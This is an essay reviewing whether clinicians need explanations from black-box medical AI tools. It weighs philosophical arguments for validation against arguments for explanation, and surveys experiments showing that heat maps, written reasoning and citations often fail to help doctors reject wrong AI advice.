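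Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief is enough to justify an action. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, in case the infection develops. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because the drugs have side effects that are worth accepting only if the baby is infected. Both groups put safety first, and they may agree about the risk.

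Explaining the algorithm's output wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about how to weigh the harm of needless antibiotics against the harm of starting them late. Doctors have to make that judgement, with the family where possible, wherever the estimate comes from. This doesn't refute the Validation View, because Holm defines it only as the view that a clinician may use a validated output in making her decision.

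In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with the gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma report in *Response to our reviewers* that the most prominent worry shared by commentators was whether reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency.

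### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

The comparison with lithium assumes that testing a tool gives a doctor the same kind of knowledge as testing a drug. Whether it does depends on the type of study:

| | Randomised trial of a drug | Validation study of a tool | Randomised trial of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The drug and its dose | The software and its threshold | The software, its threshold and the way doctors should use it |
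| What researchers measure | Patients' health | How often the output matches the diagnosis | Patients' health, or a substitute such as cancers missed at screening |
| What they find out | Whether giving the drug helps | Whether the tool is accurate | Whether using the tool helps |

The comparison with lithium works best for a tool that has been through a randomised trial, like the breast screening software in MASAI. A tool with only a validation study is more like a drug that is known to lower blood pressure but not known to prevent strokes. Unlike a drug the patient has swallowed, a tool's output has no effect until somebody acts on it. Anyone who uses this comparison to defend a black box should therefore want a trial of the tool as well as a good AUC.

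Tools also depend more on their surroundings than drugs do. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a tool's inputs can change while the software stays the same. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate in the laboratory, where the pictures were sharp, well lit and centred. In clinics, many pictures were not, and the system often couldn't read them.

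Theunissen and Browning also discuss an Epic algorithm that many hospitals used early in the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. They think using it was arguably no riskier at first than relying on the alternatives, which were hearsay and studies without peer review. Eight months later, the virus and the patients had changed and doctors knew much more about treatment, but the algorithm was the same. They argue that by then it was no longer acceptable to keep using it without independent testing.

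These examples support repeated testing, and it isn't clear that explanations would have helped. Theunissen and Browning's example of the pulse oximeter suggests that understanding a device may not be enough. The oximeter measures the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and how it works is well understood. But its developers tested it mainly on white people, and a study published in late 2020 showed that it often overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. The researchers found the error by comparing its readings with blood samples.

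A diagnostic tool also differs from a drug like lithium in that it produces a conclusion about each patient, which may conflict with the doctor's own. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes what the philosopher Maya Krishnan calls the reconciliation problem: if a doctor can't understand how a tool reached its output, she can't rationally resolve a disagreement with it. This claim is too strong, because she can respond rationally without knowing the tool's reasons if her hospital has recorded how often the tool was right in earlier disagreements. Without such a record, she is in a much worse position than a doctor who prescribes lithium.

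Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs because medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different technologies. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control. Durán and Jongsma use a similar machine to argue the opposite. They say doctors can't fully explain how an MRI scanner works but understand it well enough to be responsible for using it.

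Both examples are convincing because they concern general knowledge of when a tool is unreliable. A radiographer needs to know that movement blurs an image and that metal can distort it, but not why each point in a particular scan came out light or dark. Similarly, the dermatologist should know that her software is unreliable on the soles of the feet. Neither example shows that she needs an explanation of why it flagged this mole.

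Cinà and colleagues also argue that the use of unexplained drugs is not a good model, since medicine should try to find out why its treatments work. London could agree and still support prescribing lithium now, before its mechanism is fully understood. Cinà and colleagues are more convincing when they call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default and that the need for an explanation depends on the task. Software that helps reconstruct an image may not need one, but a tool that predicts complications might, if doctors are expected to assess the reasons for the risk.

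The comparison with drugs is weakest for tools that replace the doctor. *Machine learning in medicine*, by Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, argues that the methods for appraising drugs don't fully cover the ethical and legal problems of having a model, rather than a clinician, make high-risk decisions.

### The tool's reasons and the patient's reasons

Holm bases his case for explanations on evidence-based medicine, which combines the best available research with the doctor's expertise and the patient's values. Besides seeking the most accurate prediction, the doctor has to interpret the evidence for a particular patient and tell them what they need to know to make an informed choice. In shared decision-making, the two of them then discuss the options.

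Holm takes his main example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque AI system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. The doctor knows the system is very accurate, but she can't tell the woman why it predicts that this operation will do more good than the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation isn't enough to justify deferring to the system in such a decision.

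Few people would want to be treated like this. But an explanation of the output might not give the woman what she is missing. She would probably want to know how much the second mastectomy would improve her chance of survival. She might also ask whether anything about her, such as an inherited gene variant, makes cancer in the other breast likely. A doctor could answer both questions from research and her medical record without knowing how the system produced its ranking. If a gene variant is a good reason for the operation, it remains one whether or not the system used it.

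Conversely, the doctor could have the system's reasons and still be unable to answer. A list might show her that the woman's age and the size of the tumour contributed most to the recommendation. Such a list doesn't establish causes, as *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* points out, so it wouldn't show that removing the second breast would help. Durán and Jongsma similarly say that doctors need to be able to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works.

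Bjerring and Busch's example also leaves unclear what the system is accurate about. To rank treatments, a system must correctly predict what would happen to the same woman under each of them. Ordinary validation, which compares predictions with what happened to past patients, doesn't test this.

A well-known pneumonia model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, which doctors found absurd. London replies, in a passage that Theunissen and Browning quote, that the prediction was correct. Hospitals gave patients with asthma more aggressive care, so fewer of them died. Although the model predicted deaths under the usual care well, it would have been a terrible guide to which patients could do without that care.

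If the breast cancer system is accurate only in this sense, the doctor shouldn't follow its recommendation. She needs a study that compares the treatments. The intuition that "it has been validated" is a poor answer may therefore be correct because the validation was of the wrong kind, and that would not support the Explanation View.

The case is harder if the system has passed a randomised trial and the doctor still can't find any medical grounds for the operation. Patients who followed the system's recommendations lived longer on average, but the benefit may have come from its other recommendations. The woman could reasonably ask how patients given this recommendation fared. If they clearly did better than similar patients who kept one breast, she would, much like someone taking lithium, have good evidence of a benefit but no explanation of why it occurs. The doctor could then offer the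 operation and say openly that nobody knows why it helps, but she shouldn't press the woman to have it.

The mole is a much easier case. Removing it leaves a small scar, and a pathologist then examines the tissue. If the result is melanoma, any further treatment will rest on what the pathologist saw, so the tool's reasons will no longer matter. The dermatologist can tell the man that the chance of melanoma is about one in six, that she can't rule it out by eye, and that a biopsy will probably settle it. This is enough for him to make an informed choice. A validated tool that gives no reasons can justify a biopsy here, provided its figures apply to moles like his.

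The man is consenting to a biopsy, and he understands what it involves and why he might need one. According to *A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities*, informed consent becomes a formality when AI generates treatment plans, because patients can't comprehend the logic behind them. But patients rarely know how a laboratory analyses their blood, and people don't usually think this makes their consent to treatment based on the result meaningless.

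Theunissen and Browning describe a case in which doctors treated the patient's choice as a formality. A friend of one of the authors had been through gruelling chemotherapy that removed her cancer. Her doctors then told her that, according to an AI system, another round would make a recurrence much less likely. They couldn't say how its developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. They still pushed her hard to accept, as if the system's output settled the matter.

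An explanation, in the sense used in this debate, could have filled only one of those four gaps, the factors the tool had used. The other three concern the tool in general. Even with complete answers, the doctors would not have known how much another round of chemotherapy was worth to her, which she was in the best position to judge. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that doctors can fail to respect a patient's choice in ways that a better explanation wouldn't fix.

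Holm himself stresses that no statistical output can determine what to do, because the answer also depends on the patient's values. In his example, a patient might refuse a treatment that would stop her from doing something she loves. He is right, but the point applies equally to an output that comes with an explanation. Durán and Jongsma have a more direct remedy for a system that recommends one treatment to serve a fixed goal, such as prolonging life as much as possible. They want it to show several suitable options, with the risks and side effects of each, so that the patient can choose.

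Holm also argues that doctors need to understand the evidence they rely on, because they are responsible for deciding which evidence is relevant and justifying it to the patient. The dispute is over how much they need to understand. A doctor who relies on a blood test should know what the result means, how often it is wrong and what can distort it, but she doesn't have to know how the analyser processed this sample. Holm would need to show why she must understand more than that about an AI output.

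### Arguments that explanations are useful

Explanations may be valuable even if doctors can justifiably use a tool without them. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a less accurate but interpretable tool may sometimes do patients more good than a black box, because doctors may ignore or misuse a tool they can't understand. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is more common when people find the algorithm opaque.

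Suppose that doctors would miss 100 cancers without any help. A black box flags 90 of these, but doctors act on only 60% of its flags, so they catch 54. An interpretable tool flags only 80, but doctors act on 80% of them and catch 64. To match that result with the black box, the doctors would have to act on about 71% of its flags. (The numbers are invented, and a full comparison would also have to count false alarms.)

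Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accuse London's side of its own lethal prejudice in favour of accuracy. The accusation is fair against anyone who looks only at a tool's accuracy and ignores what happens to patients. But they don't show how often patients would do better with a less accurate but interpretable tool. They also say that designers have reason to build interpretable tools even if clinicians' preference for them is a prejudice, since a tool can't help patients if clinicians won't use it. That may be good advice for designers, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor would be justified in acting on a black box, and if her reluctance is a prejudice, she might do better to overcome it.

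Accuracy also matters less for some tasks. The same paper cites interviews in which some pathologists expected AI only to draw their attention to suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. One said that such a tool "doesn't have to be very accurate". A pathologist who checks every highlighted area can tolerate some false alarms, but she may miss a cancer that the tool fails to highlight unless she also examines the rest of the slide.

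The 2022 paper casts doubt on post hoc explanations because they add uncertainty and often leave out a great deal. The 2025 paper by Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defends them, arguing that they can be useful even though they only approximate what a black box does. For example, an explanation may help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. She would then partly understand how the tool behaves, even if the explanation was wrong about the calculation inside it. The paper also argues that explanations can help doctors make better decisions, a claim that needs to be tested by experiment.

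The paper points out that human experts' explanations often don't match the way they reached their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. London's allies use the same fact to argue that medicine can do without explanations. The fact alone supports neither the paper's conclusion nor theirs. A colleague's explanation may be useful even if it is a rationalisation, because she can answer further questions and her reasons are usually about the patient. If she says that a mole has an irregular border, the dermatologist can examine the mole to check.

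A stated reason can also be good without being the real one. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring imagine a manager who rejects a proposed improvement by citing a lack of money, but really fears its effect on his own role. The lack of money is still a good reason to refuse, but he would refuse even if the money turned up, so anyone relying on his stated reason would predict his behaviour wrongly. An unfaithful explanation of a diagnostic tool has the same limitation. "Irregular border" may be a good reason for a biopsy, but it won't help the doctor predict what the tool will do with the next lesion that has one.

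This defence doesn't amount to the Explanation View. It doesn't present post hoc explanations as a "silver bullet", and it accepts that information about a tool's reliability can also help doctors justify their decisions.

### What patients prefer

London believes that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows how it works. A 2021 study by van der Veer and colleagues gives him some support. They ran two citizens' juries, panels of ordinary people who deliberate about a policy question, on the trade-off between accuracy and explanations. Hatherley and colleagues reported in 2022 that participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings. But comparing hypothetical systems as a juror is different from deciding, as a patient, whether to have both breasts removed.

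Real patients have also been willing to accept decisions without a doctor's reasons. On the skin cancer pathway, 86% consented to an autonomous decision, though they may have wanted a quick result and might have accepted an explanation if offered one. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included its reliability, proper training for doctors and the continued involvement of a doctor. Patients may worry less about the software's reasons when a doctor stays involved because they expect the doctor to explain things.

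*Rethinking explainability* (2022) argues that explainability concerns physicians more than patients, and that its absence doesn't create a new problem in medical consultations. This is a philosophical argument, not a survey. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Søren Holm (not Sune Holm, who named the two views) take patients' interest in explanations more seriously but argue that current methods can't satisfy it. If they are right, patients who are given a heat map might still not learn what they wanted to know.

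### Middle positions

Theunissen and Browning think a doctor most needs what they call an institutional explanation, which neither accuracy scores nor post hoc explanations provide. The developers would tell her what they built the tool to do, how doctors helped design it, how they measured its accuracy, what they did to avoid bias and how often they will audit it. For a melanoma tool, she might learn that it compares the appearance of moles, much as she does, and that its training pictures came mainly from people with light skin. She would then know to be careful with its outputs for patients with dark skin.

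A list of influential features would only have confirmed that asthma lowered the pneumonia model's predicted risk. The doctors needed to know that the predictions applied only if each patient received the usual care. Theunissen and Browning conclude that engineers and doctors have to work together on site, because neither group could be expected to spot the misunderstanding alone.

An institutional explanation is the same for every patient, so it doesn't meet Holm's definition of an explanation. The proposal is better understood as a stricter form of the Validation View, in which the doctor must also understand what the testing covered. Its weakness is that she has to trust the developer's account. Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model were much better than the Michigan team's, so she would still want independent tests.

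Grote considers opacity a problem only so far as it gets in the way of building tools that work on new patients and helping doctors make good decisions with them. He compares post hoc explanation, reliabilism and interpretability by design, and finds the last the most promising. Durán and Jongsma worry that demanding interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. Cynthia Rudin's rule, as reported by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, would avoid this by ruling out black boxes for high-stakes decisions only where it hasn't been shown that no interpretable model is equally accurate. London's argument gives no reason to reject this rule, since he objects to sacrificing accuracy and the rule doesn't require that. But the rule allows a black box when it is more accurate, and the doctor then still has to decide whether to act without being given reasons.

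*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, by Blackman and Veerapen, rejects black boxes only where no clinician is in charge. Durán and Jongsma's defence of black boxes also assumes that a doctor will interpret the result and discuss it with the patient. Without a doctor, nobody notices that a photograph of a mole is blurred or asks the patient whether the mole has changed.

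An explanation of the output would not necessarily make up for the doctor's absence. If DERM clears a man's mole and the hospital discharges him, a heat map in his letter would be of little use. He would learn more if the hospital used the letter to tell him how often the software misses a melanoma, which changes in the mole should bring him back, and how to ask for a doctor to look at it.

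## Do explanations lead doctors to better decisions?

Even if a doctor can be justified in acting without an explanation, having one might help her act well. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring expect it to, and researchers have tested this by giving clinicians similar AI advice with and without explanations.

The experiments measure different outcomes. Trust is how much clinicians say they believe the tool, or how confident they feel using it. Accuracy is how often their decisions are right. Some experiments also measure how often clinicians reject the tool's wrong advice, which is the safety benefit people most hope for from explanations. An explanation can raise both trust and accuracy while making clinicians worse at rejecting wrong advice.

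Suppose the dermatologist and her software disagree about 100 moles, and biopsies show that the software was right on 60 and she was right on the other 40. If she follows the software in half of these cases, more or less at random, she gets 50 right. The software then starts showing heat maps, which make it more persuasive, and she follows it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She now gets 54 right, but she also follows wrong advice 28 times instead of 20. If the software had been right on only 40 of the moles, the same heat maps would have reduced the number she got right from 50 to 46.

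*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. Written explanations improved participants' reliance on AI advice overall, but they increased willingness to follow right and wrong advice by about the same amount. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

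### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an early large experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, to test whether heat maps would protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

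Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Half the clinicians got only the AI's predictions, and the other half also got heat maps. Three of the six predictions came from a normal model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for such a model highlighted irrelevant features like low bone density.

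Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with it:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss, but they clearly didn't recover all of it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the maps obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

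This is a problem for the calculation in which the dermatologist used a heat map to decide on a biopsy and benefited by leaving the mole in place when the map highlighted a hair or a ruler. The clinicians in the experiment also saw maps that highlighted the wrong place, but on average they kept following the model. They may not have known how to interpret the maps. To see the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia and then conclude that the prediction was worth little. Working out that the model was estimating the patient's age would have been harder still.

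The participants were fairly young (median age 34), and clinicians who specialise in reading X-rays might have understood the maps better, though there is some evidence against this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in Grad-CAM or a similar method can't explain the result.

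### Written reasons from a language model

A heat map shows only where a model reacted, while a language model can give reasons in words, which might be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test so far in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis without a list of options.

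A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
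|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges are there because Spitzer and colleagues report separate figures for cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and where it was wrong. For the lists, "followed" means that the radiologist chose the first diagnosis.)

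Only the chain of thought gave a clear gain over working without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points, but the true advantage could be almost nothing (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, this advantage was significant only at the looser 10% level.

The bigger problem is that the groups got different advice. Writing a chain of thought before the answer can change the answer, and GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote one, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more correct case can raise a group's accuracy by up to five points even if nobody reads the reasoning, which could account for much of the 7.2-point gain.

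Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. In that model, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the bare diagnosis. Second, they looked only at the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the lists, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the chain of thought had no significant effect.

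That second analysis is the fairer comparison, but it is a weak test. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and every AI-assisted group scored about 90% or higher, which left little room for an explanation to help. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. The experiment is good evidence that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its advice, but much weaker evidence that reading the steps helped radiologists judge that advice.

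Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with a chain of thought, and about as often when it came with almost no reasons. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the chain of thought was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). Perhaps they recognised those diagnoses from the images and paid little attention to the text. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, wrong reasoning would probably have put some of them off.

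The lists did surprisingly badly, given that a list of five should encourage doctors to do what they are trained to do, which is to consider several diagnoses before settling on one. In seven of the 20 cases, GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first, and in three of those the right one was further down. Yet the radiologists usually went with the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing. This could explain why they missed a correct diagnosis that wasn't on the list, but not why they passed over one that was. Some of the difference may also arise because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

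GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups of radiologists, including those it advised. A radiologist who always copied the chain-of-thought diagnosis would have scored 80%. An explanation that made the tool more persuasive would therefore have improved accuracy on this quiz just by leading radiologists to follow it more often.

### When the reasons are wrong

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the explanations were wrong only when GPT-4 made a mistake. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, deliberately used wrong explanations to test their effect. Their AI tool recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the factors behind each recommendation, such as weight and recent blood glucose.

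Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses:

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the panel's dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Clinicians' confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

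The clinicians did significantly better with the AI's dose and an explanation than without AI. But the improvement from adding the explanation to the dose was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since everyone was seeing the same patients for the third time. The clinicians' confidence rose more when they saw the explanation than it had when they saw the dose alone.

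For ten cases, the researchers replaced the real explanations with nonsense without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their contributions at random and had experts check that nothing medically plausible remained. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the less experienced clinicians. So at least some clinicians must have been reading the explanations.

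How bad this is depends on how He and colleagues measured benefit. Their score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident after reading an absurd explanation might count as harmed. It would have been more useful to know how often the nonsense led clinicians to abandon a good dose, though with eight clinicians and ten cases, the estimate would have been rough.

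A supporting citation is another kind of reason, and in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) it made physicians much more likely to give up their own answers, whether those were right or wrong. With help from a language model, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one.

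If the citations caused these differences, they raised the chance that a physician would accept a correction from the model by 43 percentage points and lowered the chance that a physician would resist the model's mistake by 57. They would then improve accuracy overall only if the model was right in more than 57% of the cases where it and the physician disagreed and one of them was right. A good model may well achieve that against an average doctor, but is less likely to against a specialist in her own field. The citations may not be the cause, however, because answers with and without them may differ in other ways. For instance, some questions are easier to find literature on.

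Lack and colleagues theorise that written reasons persuade people partly because a chain of thought reads like someone thinking, with steps such as identifying the relevant facts and revising an assumption. This makes it natural to treat the model as having a mind and judgement one could rely on. The researchers think people defer to the model only if they also believe it knows more than they do, since nobody defers to every person who can think. Decades of publicity about AI beating doctors have encouraged that belief. In an earlier study the researchers cite, participants whose AI explanation contradicted known medical facts said that "the model must know something I don't".

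The paper by Lack and colleagues makes its case without an experiment, and the radiologists' results only partly fit it. If verbal reasoning were especially good at making people defer, the radiologists should have followed wrong diagnoses more often with a chain of thought than with a bare diagnosis, but the rates were about the same. Lack and colleagues allow for this, since they say that deference depends on the user and the task. Their stronger objection is that a doctor may accept a wrong answer even when the explanation faithfully shows how the model reached it. Jabbour's clinicians had a fair indication of what the biased model was reacting to, but it didn't help them much.

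### What the reviews found

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Taken at face value, the results are encouraging:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

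"Safety" here mostly means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. It has by far the fewest studies and the worst results. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases where the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong predictions. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasing amounts of explanation, and the extra detail made them less accurate than with the simplest version of the AI's advice.

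The 23 positive results for accuracy are less impressive than they look. A study could count as positive if clinicians did better than they had without any AI, and in that case the improvement may come from the prediction and not the explanation. One of the 23 had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The review lists this as a positive effect, from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the heat map's share of it was 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. If each neurosurgeon read every scan, that is about seven more correct readings out of 875. And 31% of the changes of mind that the heat maps prompted were for the worse. (Ud Din and colleagues say all this themselves elsewhere in the review.)

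The same problem affects individual papers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that people detected far more strep infections with explained AI advice than with a standard clinical scoring rule. But one of its three groups got figures on the AI's performance instead of an explanation, and sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three. The AI's advice therefore helped about as much with performance figures as with an explanation.

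*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data on expert dermatologists assessing skin cancer, which Chanda and colleagues published in 2024. It found that AI advice with explanations did not improve on the same kind of advice without them. Collecting the judgements of people and AI separately and combining them by a rule raised accuracy by three percentage points.

Most of the 51 studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. Counting positive studies gives a study of six people the same weight as a study of 60. Small studies are more likely to miss a real effect, but they are also more likely to produce striking results by chance, which are easier to publish.

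*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a more encouraging experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, counting both agreement with correct recommendations and rejection of incorrect ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though sometimes they made clinicians accept more wrong advice. Learning that a tool is generally poor is useful, but spotting a good tool's occasional error is a different skill, and the same review found that clinicians often couldn't do it reliably.

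Few studies measured enough to show why the results differ so much. According to an earlier version of that review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, only five studies measured all three of clinicians' attitudes, their decisions to accept or reject advice, and their performance. Without all three, a researcher can see that accuracy failed to rise but not whether doctors ignored the explanation, misread it, or made a mistake by following it.

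The type of explanation may matter too. The two positive safety studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review both had doctors compare evidence. In one, with ten clinicians, the software gave arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs are sensible and deserve bigger trials. The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations is a randomised study of 118 non-experts, but its main results were about their understanding, trust and satisfaction.

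### From online cases to the clinic

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or archived images, so the clinicians couldn't examine the patient or order another test, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Researchers also have to include a lot of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI predictions came from the biased model. A tool that a hospital would buy should be wrong much less often, so the harm per patient should be smaller. But a doctor who has seen a tool get 200 cases right in a row may be even less inclined to read its reasons carefully.

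Only four of the 51 imaging studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians AI readings of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM heat maps during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, across three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. We can't tell from either result what the explanations contributed unless the same doctors also worked with unexplained predictions. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients ended up healthier, or followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the tool.

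### Novices and experts

Less experienced doctors have the most to gain from a good tool, but they are also the easiest to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows how large the problem is, but it didn't vary the explanations, so it doesn't show whether giving reasons would reduce it.

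The insulin study suggests that explanations affect novices most, for better or worse. Its significant gains in accuracy were among clinicians with one to three years of experience, and nonsense explanations hurt the same group most. This makes sense, because clinicians need to know a fair amount about insulin to recognize an absurd explanation. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, which Lack and colleagues cite, laypeople given explanations of skin diagnoses tended to follow wrong advice, while experienced primary care physicians resisted it better.

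In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists benefited from the chain of thought to a similar extent regardless of experience. But the less experienced half included anyone with under 12 years in radiology, so the study compared experts with more senior experts.

Expertise also depends on the case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians decided how to manage patients with complicated sepsis. Without AI, they chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. A qualified doctor can be close to a novice on a case like that and may have little knowledge to check the AI's reasons against.

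Junior and senior doctors also seem to use explanations differently. Zhu and colleagues tested the AICare system with 16 clinicians. The junior ones clicked around less and used the display to organise their own analysis, while the senior ones searched the underlying data for reasons to disagree with the system. With the system, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but they were no more accurate. More confidence without more accuracy may not be good for patients, since a doctor who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague.

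### When clinicians look for reasons

An explanation can help only if the doctor looks at it. Jin and colleagues surveyed six neurosurgeons, and five said they would probably consult a heat map when they doubted the AI's prediction.

If doctors looked at explanations only when they disagreed with the software, they would save time, but even a very good explanation couldn't catch the mistakes they share with it. If a dermatologist and her software both think that a melanoma is harmless, she has no reason to open the heat map, so she won't notice that it is centred on a hair. These cases won't be rare among the melanomas they both miss, because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

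Doctors may also fail to scrutinize an explanation when they should. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. That isn't surprising, because a doctor has no reason to look harder until she suspects the advice is unsafe.

In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians wanted explanations mainly for complex patients and difficult decisions. A nurse saw less need for them when software suggests a bed for a patient than when it helps distinguish pneumonia from chronic lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. A senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their decision. Reconsidering can correct a mistake, but it can also lead a doctor to abandon a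 correct judgment.

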